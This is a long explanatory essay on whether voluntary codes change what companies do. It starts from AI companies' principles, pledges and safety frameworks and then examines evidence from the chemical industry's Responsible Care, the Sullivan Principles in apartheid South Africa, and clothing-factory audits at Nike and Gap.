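# Do voluntary AI principles change what companies do?

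## What is a voluntary code, and how can its effect be measured?

A voluntary code is a set of rules for conduct that a company adopts without being legally required to. Companies have written and signed such codes for decades, often after a scandal or under threat of regulation, to deal with matters such as toxic waste, child labour and bribery. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now have their own codes, most of which have no legal force. Researchers have already spent years working out how to tell whether voluntary codes change what companies do, by studying chemical plants and clothing factories.

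Many codes give outsiders little to check. *Codes of Corporate Conduct* (2001) reviews 246 codes, of which individual companies had issued 118 and trade associations 92. It was published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. About a quarter of the codes that dealt with labour mentioned monitoring, the regular collection of information about what a company does under a code. Only 18% of the codes that dealt with the environment mentioned measurable objectives. These shares are a rough guide because the sample was not representative and some companies keep the details in internal manuals.

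### The forms AI promises take

The loosest form of voluntary code is a set of AI principles, in which a company publishes the values or limits it says will guide its work on AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has five, which its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), presented in *Our principles*. One is universal prosperity, which OpenAI (2026) explains in a single sentence of its policy agenda: "We want a future where everyone can have an excellent life." It would be hard to show that a company had breached that principle. A commitment, by contrast, is a promise to do, or not to do, something specific enough for others to check. Principles can contain commitments. Google's, for example, included a pledge on weapons and surveillance from 2018 until the company dropped it, a change that SiliconANGLE reported in *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

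Companies also make pledges to governments. For example, leading AI organisations agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in May 2024, and more had joined by February 2025. The White House had obtained a similar set of commitments in 2023. A government can ask a company about its progress on a pledge, but it usually has no power to penalise the company for an unsatisfactory answer.

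The most detailed form is the safety framework, in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which Google describes as its approach to "identifying and mitigating severe risks from advanced AI models". The forms overlap, as in *Our AI Principles*, where Google says its broader principles inform the framework. A framework can be far more precise than a statement of values, but the company still writes it, interprets it and can rewrite it.

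### Four things "it works" can mean

Suppose an AI company signs a pledge to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Signing is adoption, which is the easiest thing to count. Running the tests is compliance. If the company runs tests that it would otherwise have skipped, or holds back a model because of a result, the pledge has had an effect. The outcome is whether the pledge achieves its purpose of reducing harm to people.

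People who say that a code "works" often switch between meaning that companies comply with it, that it changes their conduct, and that it makes the public safer. A company that pledges to run tests it already runs can comply fully without changing its conduct. A pledge can also change a company's conduct without making the public safer, because the tests miss the danger or because a rival releases an equally capable model without testing it.

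A code may benefit its members even when its effect on anyone else is unknown. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), studied how an accident at one American chemical firm harmed other firms in the industry. This spillover grew after a major crisis and shrank once the industry had set up its own programme. The reduction helped chemical companies, but it does not show that people living next to the plants were any safer.

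### What would have happened anyway

Effect is the hardest of the four to measure because it involves comparing what a company did with what it would have done without the code, which nobody observed. AI companies seldom say anything about this counterfactual. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, recommend that companies report what they did under each commitment and whether they would have done the same without it.

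Simply comparing companies that signed a code with those that didn't can give a very misleading estimate of its effect. In an invented example, inspectors score companies out of 100 for safety. Signatories, the companies that have formally signed the code, average 70 and the others average 50, so the code appears to be worth 20 points. But if the signatories already scored higher before the code existed, some or all of that difference may have other causes.

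| | Before the code | After the code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 65 | 70 | +5 |
| Others | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Gap | 15 | 20 | +5 |

Fifteen of the 20 points were there before anyone signed. That is a selection effect, a difference between signatories and others that existed before anyone signed, and it arises easily, since a careful company gives up little by promising to be careful. At most 5 points can be credited to the code. Even those 5 may have another cause: the signatories may have been improving already, or a large customer may have been pressing them. (The ceiling assumes that signatories would not have got worse without the code, and that the code did not also prop up the others.)

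Selection can also bring in companies with bad records. They have a lot to gain from looking respectable, especially if nobody checks whether they follow the code. They can then free-ride, benefiting from the code's reputation without doing what it requires.

Companies that sign a voluntary code without changing what they do are usually decoupling, which means they adopt a policy formally but keep their daily practice as it was. They can do this without lying. For example, the chemical industry's code required members to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a firm could meet this requirement with a programme to use less paper in its offices.

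### Responsible Care

King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, remains a good model of how to test a voluntary code. The programme grew out of a loss of public trust. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one careless firm could damage them all. In October 1989 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, ratified Responsible Care, and the association made it a condition of membership.

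The programme had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices. Each year, members graded their own progress and sent in the result with their chief executive's signature. Companies that broke the code faced almost no consequences. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

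Responsible Care could be properly tested because US law requires factories above a certain size to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals each year, whether or not their owners have joined the programme. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the rest served as the comparison group. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

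Members started out dirtier than comparable firms, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was statistically significant in the simpler regressions but not in models that compare each firm only with itself over time, largely because few firms joined or left during the period, which left little change to study. King and Lenox therefore urged caution about saying that the programme slowed members' improvement, but they were more confident that it had not sped it up.

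The researchers also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1990, the rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points a year, compared with under 2 points for members. The researchers raise the possibility that Responsible Care affected non-members more than members, by drawing the attention of campaigners and regulators to firms that had not joined. If so, the code also changed the comparison group's behaviour, and comparing members with that group understates the programme's effect on the industry as a whole.

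The programme may have reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) followed 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69%. In the raw figures, accidents were more common at member firms, occurring in 1.59% of plant-years compared with 1.12% at other firms (slides for the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*). Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation is that the firms that joined had more hazardous plants, which they estimate would have had a rate of 4.31% without the programme.

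That counterfactual rate is nearly four times the rate non-members actually had, so the result depends heavily on the method. The researchers needed a factor that made a firm more likely to join but didn't directly affect its accidents. They used the share of a firm's toxic releases that other air-pollution rules would force it to cut anyway. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

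A code might plausibly reduce accidents but not pollution. Accidents bring liability and insurance costs, and managers can prevent some of them by paying more attention. Cutting emissions often means buying new equipment, with no profit in return.

### What outside certification added

Critics of Responsible Care had long wanted someone outside each company's control to verify that its information was true. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 member facilities with nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but these were not audits. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter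 of facilities were willing and able to share the information.

By 2002 the industry was promising stronger measures. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to the research by pointing to a modernised management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 the association, by then the American Chemistry Council, required every member to obtain certification from an independent third party and renew it every three years. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the study with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

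The change in the rules gave researchers a second test. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and detected no average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either. Certification may still have helped a little, or only at some plants, but not enough to show up in the averages.

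This may be partly because the certifiers looked at management practice. A certifier can correctly confirm that a plant has a waste-reduction procedure and a manager in charge of it even if the plant emits as much as before. Li and colleagues suggest that certification added no pressure to prevent accidents because safety was already in every firm's interest. They also found no significant safety advantage for members between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up.

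### How each kind of evidence can mislead

Company reports are the most plentiful evidence and the easiest for companies to shape. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported a 45% fall in members' sulphur oxide emissions since 2017 and a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants. The 2025 edition reported a 39% fall in sulphur oxide emissions *intensity* and a 6% fall in hazardous pollutants, again since 2017. Intensity measures emissions against output, so it can fall while total emissions rise. The shift in hazardous pollutants could reflect real cuts, newer data or a change in reporting, and readers cannot tell which from the two sheets. The American Chemistry Council states on its page *Protecting the Environment* that it "cannot, and does not, independently verify" the figures.

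Relying on disclosure can also be unfair to companies. Wang and colleagues scored AI companies only on public documents, and they acknowledge that a company may keep a commitment without publishing anything about it, for instance because describing its security measures would help an attacker.

An audit gives someone outside the company a chance to check its conduct, but auditors normally test compliance with a written standard, so a perfect result means little if the standard is weak. An audit also cannot show what the company would have done without the code.

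A before-and-after comparison can't separate a code's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the same years. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole US chemical industry fell by nearly 50% over the decade that King and Lenox studied. A trade association looking only at its members could have credited Responsible Care with their share of that fall. The Duke Chronicle reported that Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Comparing members with non-members helps but introduces other problems. For example, members may report their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier by comparison than they are.

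Researchers can address selection with an experiment, introducing the code at randomly chosen sites and comparing the results with those at other sites. But the sites that agree to take part are probably not the worst ones, and managers may behave better while someone is measuring them. Such experiments aren't feasible with the leading AI companies, because only a few firms build the most capable models, many of them have signed the same pledges, and researchers can't assign a company like Google to a control group. Researchers instead have to compare a company with its own past and look closely at the times when keeping a promise would have put it at a disadvantage.

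## Did the Sullivan Principles change companies in South Africa?

American companies that ignored the Sullivan Principles, a voluntary code for their operations in South Africa, risked losing some of their largest shareholders, a penalty that Responsible Care lacked. The code ran from 1977 to 1994, the last years of apartheid, South Africa's legal system of racial segregation and white rule. Seidman (2003), in *Monitoring Multinationals*, argues that the code is the closest anyone has come to monitoring companies across borders, and adds that people who propose new codes often cite it but rarely look at how it worked.

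### From a shareholder vote to a code

Leon Sullivan was a Baptist minister in Philadelphia who ran a jobs programme for young black people. In late 1970, when campaigners were demanding that General Motors (GM) appoint black directors, the company invited him onto its board. At his first shareholder meeting, in May 1971, an Episcopal bishop proposed that GM leave South Africa. Sullivan broke with management to support the proposal, which won 1.29% of the shares voted.

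Over the next few years Sullivan came to support reform from within, which American managers and a few moderate black leaders urged on him when he visited South Africa in 1975. In January 1976 he invited 19 senior executives, including the heads of IBM and GM, to help him write a code. Twelve companies signed it on 1 March 1977. Under its six principles, which Thomson reprints in a history of US policy towards apartheid South Africa, signatories promised to desegregate their eating, washing and work facilities, to employ people fairly, and to give equal pay for equal or comparable work. They also promised to train black and other non-white employees for better jobs, to promote more of them into management, and to improve their lives outside work through housing, schools and health care.

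The first version did not require companies to challenge central laws of apartheid such as job reservation, which kept many skilled jobs for white workers, and the pass laws, which controlled where black people could go. It also did not require them to recognise unions, apparently because several important companies refused to accept this. These gaps weakened the promises that remained. Equal pay for equal work costs a company little if the law keeps black workers out of better-paid jobs. When Sullivan later commissioned a report on what black workers wanted, family life and freedom of movement headed their list, according to *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (2023), a history of the code that draws on interviews with former workers and trade unionists.

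Some companies could also comply with part of the code without doing anything new. In April 1977 Union Carbide wrote to Sullivan about the "whites-only" signs on its toilets. Four of its mining and manufacturing sites had none, a fifth had removed them about a year earlier, and a sixth the previous week. One sign was still up at the Johannesburg office. The company wanted to keep the signs down, and thought the best way to do that was "to be quiet about it".

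### Why companies signed

In June 1976 police fired on a student demonstration in Soweto, a black township outside Johannesburg, and set off a national uprising. By the following spring American students were occupying university buildings to demand that their universities sell shares in companies operating in South Africa. Harvard responded in 1977 with "selective investment", keeping shares only in companies that could show they were promoting reform. Sullivan's new code was the only available way to identify them. Other universities, pension funds, cities and state legislatures followed. Boston University's *The Sullivan Principles* explains that investors sold their shares in companies that did not follow the code.

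*Financial Implications of South African Divestment* (Grossman and Sharpe, 1986) found that selling only the companies that failed to comply with the Sullivan Principles excluded a fairly small part of the market and had little effect on returns. Selling every company with South African links had larger consequences. The principles therefore gave university trustees an inexpensive way to respond to their students, and gave companies a way to stay in South Africa.

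Even so, most American companies in South Africa did not sign the code in its early years. By October 1981, 144 of roughly 350 had signed, according to Schmidt's *One Step--in the Wrong Direction*. The table uses figures that Thomson compiled, mostly from the code's own annual reports and from groups tracking divestment. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Year | Signatories | Share of signatories reporting | Spending on community programmes ($ million) | US colleges divesting | US companies leaving South Africa |
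|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 117 | 94% | 3.6 | 12 | – |
| 1980 | 137 | 87% | 12.8 | 6 | – |
| 1982 | 146 | 82% | 20.2 | 4 | – |
| 1984 | 128 | 90% | 10.1 | 5 | 8 |
| 1985 | 181 | 81% | 17.6 | 52 | 36 |
| 1986 | 184 | 70% | 25.9 | 42 | 53 |
| 1987 | 92 | 100% | 33.2 | 3 | 56 |

The number of signatories jumped in 1985, when divestment spread across American campuses and President Ronald Reagan ordered an end to government trade assistance for companies that did not apply the Principles. The timing suggests that companies signed in response to these pressures. Signing did not guarantee that a company would even send in a report, and in 1986 about 55 of the 184 signatories did not.

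Sullivan made the code stricter over the same years. In 1979 he added support for black workers' right to join government-registered unions, and for changes to the laws that kept migrant workers apart from their families. A South African government inquiry, the Wiehahn Commission, had recommended legal recognition for such unions four months earlier, so on this point the code followed official policy. Strikes and a shortage of skilled labour were already pushing the government towards recognition, though the committee of signatories overseeing the code claimed that the Principles had prompted the commission. By 1985 signatories had to oppose apartheid publicly and work to dismantle it.

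Seidman thinks companies agreed to these additions because anti-apartheid groups never accepted the code and kept demanding complete withdrawal, which made a tougher code look tolerable by comparison.

### How Arthur D. Little graded companies

In 1977, groups of middle managers from the signatory companies designed reporting forms. They planned to keep each company's answers private and publish only a combined report. But investors could not use combined results to decide which shares to keep. Arthur D. Little, the Massachusetts firm that Sullivan had asked to compile the report, began to publish a grade for each company, and by 1979 it had a separate office for the work. Sullivan let Reid Weedon, who headed that office, make most of the decisions about how to monitor the companies.

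Arthur D. Little wrote a questionnaire, which managers in South Africa filled in. Each company's local auditors had to confirm some figures, such as payroll. Arthur D. Little then sorted the companies into numbered categories. Category I meant that a company was making acceptable progress, and lower categories included companies that needed to do more or had not reported. The signatories jointly paid about $18,000 a month for this work and complained about the cost.

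The signatories hired Arthur D. Little together, so a single company with a bad grade could not easily fire the firm. This made it more independent than an auditor each company hires for itself, as clothing brands later did for factory inspections. But its information came almost entirely from the companies. Arthur D. Little did no research of its own, and nobody outside the companies checked the numbers of black employees, trainees and job openings they reported. The firm also did not ask workers, unions or the communities that received donations whether the companies' answers were true.

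The questions were also unclear, because Arthur D. Little's charts never defined "black", which in South Africa could mean Africans alone or Africans and Asians together. Apartheid treated these groups differently, and a company could have reported progress for its black staff while promoting very few Africans.

### What the grades encouraged

Many parent companies tied their South African managers' bonuses to Arthur D. Little's grades. An officer of Reader's Digest in South Africa said that some executives wanted the top rating for moral reasons, but "all needed the highest rating for business reasons". Managers complained that they couldn't tell how the firm set the grades, but within about five years they had worked out that giving money to black communities was the most reliable way to get a good one.

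Community spending was the only principle in the questionnaire that Arthur D. Little assessed entirely from verified data. A manager could prove a donation with a receipt, whereas promoting black staff could take years and provoke white employees. By the mid-1980s, signatories were competing to pay for classrooms and ambulances, and their work on desegregation and promotion had faded.

Spending rose from $3.6 million in 1978 to $33.2 million in 1987, or from about $31,000 to $361,000 per signatory. Thomson's annual figures add up to roughly $165 million over the decade, including $78.5 million through 1983. The Heritage Foundation's *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* (1984) gives a consistent figure of more than $78 million. Spending grew faster in rand than in dollars because the rand lost almost half its value between 1983 and 1987.

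The clearest change in conduct that the code produced was that companies spent money outside the factory. Many South African executives objected at first, but they did it once their grades depended on it. Nobody measured what the money achieved, and the monitors never checked whether companies had consulted employees about these projects, as the code required. Seidman also reports the criticism that the focus on spending discouraged companies from using their particular strengths. Reader's Digest, for instance, adopted schools and bought ambulances but apparently never considered printing anti-racist articles in its magazine.

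### Jobs and pay

At companies that signed the principles, the share of supervisors who were black, "coloured" (the South African term for people of mixed ancestry) or Asian rose from 3% in 1977 to 16% in 1993. This is the best result the code's supporters can cite, but the code did not cause all of the increase.

Some promotions would probably have happened anyway, because employers were short of skilled workers throughout the period and the government began to dismantle job reservation in 1979. The group of signatories also changed as many companies left the country in the 1980s. If those that stayed were the ones promoting more black staff, the average would have risen without any company changing its practice. A deep recession had the opposite effect, leaving little room for hiring and training. The 3% and 16% figures alone cannot separate these influences.

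Accounts from inside the factories suggest how a company could promote black workers and leave the racial order much as it was. When GM promoted some of its black workers, it also upgraded white hourly workers, which preserved the gap between them. Mpumi Cilibe, a black worker at Ford, recalled that black graduates became management trainees but never managers. At a conference in 1980, a trade union official warned that a company could replace a "Whites Only" sign with one reading "Senior Staff Only". Changing the sign would be decoupling if no black employee could reach a senior post.

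Seidman finds no evidence that signatories narrowed the gap between average black and white wages. That finding rests on an early version of Bernasek and Porter's *Private Pressure for Social Change in South Africa* (1997), so the two are not independent evidence. Bernasek and Porter studied employment growth, wages and promotion at a sample of signatories and concluded that the code's impact was "modest at best".

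### Union rights

As far as outsiders could tell, Arthur D. Little never monitored the principle on union rights. In the three years after the Wiehahn Commission reported, only nine American companies signed formal recognition agreements with unions representing black workers. Yet 31 companies were in the top category in 1982, so at least 22 of them had no such agreement. Hewlett-Packard, which was consistently top-rated, argued that it should not have to recognise unions in South Africa because it recognised none anywhere else.

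Two companies show how far a grade could be from a company's treatment of its workers. BorgWarner, a car parts maker, agreed in 1980 to negotiate with a union, which soon more than doubled the workers' minimum monthly wage. Arthur D. Little put BorgWarner in Category III, for companies that did not meet its basic requirements. Colgate-Palmolive had the highest rating, and it spent 16 months resisting the Chemical Workers' Industrial Union, at first refusing even to meet its representatives. (BorgWarner may have done badly on other principles. But a grade that combined them all could not warn an investor about Colgate.)

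The union used the code to press Colgate to keep its promises, which the code's authors had not planned. An organiser, Chris Bonner, wrote to Sullivan that Colgate was breaking those promises, and black workers cited the code when they tried to use the white changing room. The union then called a national boycott of Colgate's soap and toothpaste, handed out more than 15,000 posters and stickers, and voted to strike. Colgate signed a recognition agreement in August 1981. Bonner remembered the code as a useful tool because its demands were concrete. It helped the union argue its case, but the boycott and the threatened strike made Colgate give way.

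### How signatories compared with other companies

Researchers had no data on the treatment of black workers in South Africa comparable to the emissions reports they used to test Responsible Care. Bernasek and Porter sampled only companies that had signed the Sullivan Principles, so it is hard to say what those companies would have done without them.

The available comparisons are rough and inconsistent. Union activists in the 1980s told researchers that signatories were no more likely than other multinationals to let shop stewards move freely around a plant, and no less likely to call the police during a strike. Many of the activists had not heard of the code. Pat Horn, who ran literacy classes for factory workers, remembered that people at American companies and signatories generally fared better than those at South African ones. A South African study of 282 firms found that the 74 multinationals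 were more favourable to unions than local firms. But not all foreign-owned firms had signed the code, and the difference may be a selection effect.

In 1978 Congress required companies to demonstrate good employment practices in South Africa before they could get support there from the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that backs American exports. More than 100 companies had by then signed the Sullivan Principles, which promised such practices. According to Thomson, companies were unable or unwilling to meet the Bank's criteria, and its business in South Africa shrank. This suggests that signing the code was much easier than proving compliance to a government agency, though some companies may have decided that the support wasn't worth the paperwork.

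### Divestment and share prices

Falling share prices probably don't explain why companies gave in to pressure over South Africa. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) looked at how prices moved when investors or legislators announced new pressure, and when companies announced that they were leaving. It found little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, because those operations were such a small part of their business. Research from the 1980s had also found that changes in Sullivan grades did not affect share prices much.

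Executives must have felt the pressure in some other way. By 1987 every major American company in South Africa had faced a shareholder resolution about its presence there, and managers spoke of the "hassle factor", the time and embarrassment that a minor operation caused them. They may also have feared financial losses that never came. Because South Africa contributed so little to these companies' profits, they could comply with the principles or leave the country at little cost.

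Investor pressure appears to have made the Sullivan Principles effective, but also to have driven out some of the companies that were following them. *South African Disinvestment*, a statistical study from 1988, found that companies with a large share of institutional owners were more likely to take part in fair employment and social programmes, but also more likely to withdraw. Those that withdrew left less progressive employers in their place.

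### The 1986 law and the end of the code

Banks left for their own reasons. In July 1985 much of South Africa's short-term foreign debt came due at once, and Chase Manhattan, an American bank that had defended lending to South Africa in the 1960s, refused to renew its loans. Other banks did the same, and the rand collapsed. Thirty-six American companies left that year, up from eight in 1984, as the economy failed and violence spread in the townships.

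A 1985 bill in Congress would have made the Sullivan Principles compulsory for American companies with more than 25 employees in South Africa. Reagan stopped the bill by signing the order on trade assistance five hours before the Senate was due to decide on its own version. As the violence continued, Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over his veto in October 1986. The Act banned most new investment and imports of South African coal, iron, steel, uranium and textiles. It also contained a code of conduct for American employers, and companies that did not implement the Principles still lost government trade assistance.

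This made the code less voluntary, though the penalty was mild. The rest of the Act was hard to enforce too. Customs officials told Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office that they had received no extra resources to enforce it. In *South Africa* (1987), the auditors counted 31 customs investigations and one conviction in the Act's first year or so. Notes in the U.S. Code (2020) show that Congress repealed most of the Act in November 1993 but kept the code-of-conduct requirements in force longer. So anything signatories achieved after 1986, including part of the rise in black supervisors, came when they had a legal reason to act as well as a voluntary commitment.

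Another 53 companies left in 1986 and 56 in 1987. Thomson attributes many of these departures to the Act, but companies had begun leaving before Congress passed it. A later GAO report, also called *South Africa*, found that more than half of American companies had withdrawn after 1984, yet American direct investment had risen by 4% because companies reinvested about $199 million of their earnings. Investment fell later, from $2.6 billion before the uprising to $900 million in 1992.

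In 1985 Sullivan announced that he would call on companies to leave South Africa if apartheid had not ended within 24 months. Apartheid continued, and in 1987 he withdrew his support for the code, arguing that the signatories' presence now looked like support for the regime. The number of signatories halved that year, from 184 to 92. It is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to Sullivan, because so many companies were leaving anyway. The remaining signatories kept the code going until 1994, with less money and very little attention.

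### Did managers change their minds?

The people who ran the code thought it had changed how companies behaved and how managers saw their responsibilities. Sal Marzullo, a Mobil executive who chaired the signatories' joint body, wrote that they had "begun to perceptibly change attitudes among many white South Africans". Prakash Sethi and Oliver Williams, business ethicists who worked closely with Sullivan, thought the reliance on Arthur D. Little had weakened the code, but Williams still thought it showed the rewards of acting early. Some workers also thought the code had helped, and one wrote to Sullivan in 1983 that black workers saw the Principles as "a ray of sunshine".

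Seidman accepts that the grades and bonuses affected managers and may have changed the culture of some subsidiaries. But she stresses that it took thousands of activists, working for decades and through some of the country's richest institutions, to obtain moderate promises that companies kept unevenly. The activists were also campaigning against an unusually clear injustice, and disputes over overtime or late wages are seldom as clear. She concludes that codes are "only a feeble substitute" for national regulation and unions.

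Seidman has the stronger case. Executives did start to talk differently. In 1965 the chairman of Chase Manhattan told shareholders, "We can't be responsible for the social affairs of a country", but by the mid-1980s business leaders were saying that American companies had a moral duty to stay. That argument was also convenient for companies under pressure to leave, and they did not always act on it. In 1987 a GM spokesman published an essay calling it "imperative" for American companies to remain, just as GM was selling its South African subsidiary.

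Weedon had a professional interest in the code's success, but one of his stories supports Seidman's view better than his own. A South African manager had raised his company from the lowest grade to the highest. The next day, its American parent announced that it had sold the business to a South African conglomerate. At their first meeting, the new owners told the manager to stop running the company as a charitable institution and to end the activities he had started under the Principles. He may well have believed in the Principles by then, but the activities had depended on an owner who needed the grade.

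## Did codes of conduct and audits improve clothing factories?

Clothing brands' codes of conduct have made many factories safer and probably shortened the working week at some, but they have done very little to help workers form unions. Audits had the clearest effect when factories stood to lose orders if they failed. Much of the evidence comes from Nike and Gap, which let researchers study their internal audit records.

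The companies that signed the Sullivan Principles were responsible for their own subsidiaries, whereas clothing brands mostly write codes for factories they don't own. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) reports that in the mid-2000s Nike had 24,291 employees, but more than 600,000 people made its products, in over 800 factories across 51 countries. It also describes how Nike's managers at first took no responsibility for the people in those factories. Nike wrote a code for its suppliers in 1992, but scandals over low pay in Indonesia and child labour in Pakistan and Cambodia continued to damage the company. In 1998 its co-founder Phil Knight said that Nike's products had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse".

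### How a code reaches a factory

A brand makes its code a condition of doing business with its suppliers. Nike's suppliers have to sign the code and post it in their factories. Gap's suppliers agree to limits on overtime and to rules on employment contracts and safety. Where local law is stricter than Gap's code, they have to follow the law.

The next step is a social audit, an inspection of a supplier's working conditions that the buyer or the supplier usually pays for. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) describes Gap's audits. Auditors, most of them Gap's own staff, spend a day or two at each factory every year. They check fire exits and ventilation, compare payroll records with legal standards, and interview managers and between 5 and 50 workers. They can record more than 700 kinds of violation. Back at the regional office, they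 enter their findings into a computer system that scores the factory and marks it as passing or failing.

The audit also produces a corrective action plan, which lists the violations and sets deadlines for fixing them. Gap's staff help factories make the fixes, for instance by explaining how to reorganise production so that it needs less overtime. Auditors return, usually about a year later, to see what has changed. A factory that keeps failing is supposed to lose its orders, but Amengual and Distelhorst cite survey evidence that only a small minority of buyers use penalties such as ending the relationship.

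### Where audits go wrong

Nike's most thorough audit took 48 hours over several days, and the factory knew about it in advance. A manager with notice can clear a blocked fire exit and let the boxes pile up again afterwards. Nike also belonged to the Fair Labor Association, a body of companies, universities and campaign groups whose inspectors arrived unannounced. They visited 5% of Nike's suppliers a year, so they would inspect the average factory once every 20 years.

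Wages and hours are harder to observe than fire exits, so auditors rely on payslips and time sheets produced by the factory. Gap's auditors compare these documents with what workers tell them, and about 5% of Gap's audits recorded a document transparency violation of the highest severity. That figure excludes any false records that the auditors believed. Interviews can also mislead auditors if managers have coached the workers.

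Auditors may also have reasons not to look hard for violations. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits. One large auditing firm carried them out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2006, according to Human Rights Watch, a campaign group. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before, when the team was all male, and when it had less experience or training. They also reported fewer when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit.

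Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from others in ways that the records don't capture, so experiments that change how auditors are paid give better evidence on whether being paid by the supplier makes auditors lenient. But auditors do describe pressure to be lenient. Some gave Human Rights Watch examples of requests to delete findings, or to share serious ones by email or in conversation instead of in the report.

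Nike moved its in-depth audits in-house after several scandals over outside auditors in the late 1990s, including one about Ernst & Young's audit of a supplier in Vietnam. This made the audits more consistent, but it meant Nike was judging the results of its own programme.

A factory that supplies several brands may have to satisfy several codes. By 2003 there were more than 1,000 corporate codes, according to a World Bank estimate cited by Locke and colleagues. Some came with guides that specified the exact position of fire extinguishers. Suppliers told the researchers that they moved the extinguishers depending on which brand's auditor was coming. This is a small example of decoupling, and a rational one, because a single position could not satisfy guides that conflicted.

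A brand's buying department can undo its auditors' work. When a brand changes an order late or insists on a short deadline, the factory has to either break the overtime limit or deliver late, and only late delivery reliably costs it money. Nike concluded that its own purchasing practices had led to overtime violations at its suppliers.

Factories have little to gain commercially from improving. *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* (Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin, 2019) matched audits with purchase orders at a retailer known for taking labour conditions seriously. The retailer dropped some factories with poor records, but it didn't buy more from those that improved. If anything, orders tended to rise at factories whose standards had got worse.

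### What Nike's records showed

Locke and colleagues had two measures of conditions at Nike's suppliers that moved in opposite directions. The first was the score from the 48-hour audit, on which 100 meant full compliance with the code. The 575 factories that Nike had audited this way averaged 65, with individual scores from about 20 to 90. Factories in the Americas averaged 77 and those in South Asia 58. Scores were higher in countries with a stronger rule of law, which suggests that the effect of a private code depends partly on public institutions.

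Nike had audited 117 of these factories twice, and their average rose from 64 to 70. On this evidence conditions were improving modestly.

The second measure was a grade from A to D, which Nike's local compliance manager gave each factory after considering all the audits and visits. The researchers compared the first and last grades of 763 factories. Grades rose at 22%, stayed the same at 42% and fell at 36%.

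One explanation, suggested by some of Nike's compliance managers, is that factories were learning how to pass the 48-hour audit. The audit relied heavily on documents, which a supplier can prepare, while the grade also reflected what local staff thought was happening on the factory floor. But Nike had also become more demanding over these years, so some factories may have received a lower grade for the same conditions. The records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

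The records also included no factories without the code for comparison. Locke and colleagues concluded that monitoring alone had produced limited and perhaps mixed results. That is a fair reading of the records, which, if biased, were probably biased in the company's favour.

### What workers and managers reported

The Ethical Trading Initiative (ETI) is a British alliance of companies, trade unions and campaign groups whose company members require their suppliers to follow a common code. From 2003 to 2006, researchers at the University of Sussex, commissioned by the ETI, studied whether workers had benefited. *The ETI code of labour practice* (Barrientos and Smith, 2006) reports that the codes of 29 member companies covered more than 20,000 suppliers, of which about 9,000 had undergone any assessment.

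The Ethical Trading Initiative's *Main findings and recommendations* gives detailed results from visits to 25 farms, packhouses and factories in five countries and interviews with over 400 workers. The researchers asked people what had changed since the code was introduced and why. Only 12 of the sites made clothing or footwear, six in India and six in Vietnam.

| Change that interviewees attributed at least partly to codes | Sites, out of 25 |
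|---|---|
| Safer or healthier conditions | 20 |
| Shorter regular or overtime hours | 16 |
| At least the minimum wage for some workers who had not received it | 9 |
| Less discrimination | 5 |
| More union members or a new collective agreement | 0 |

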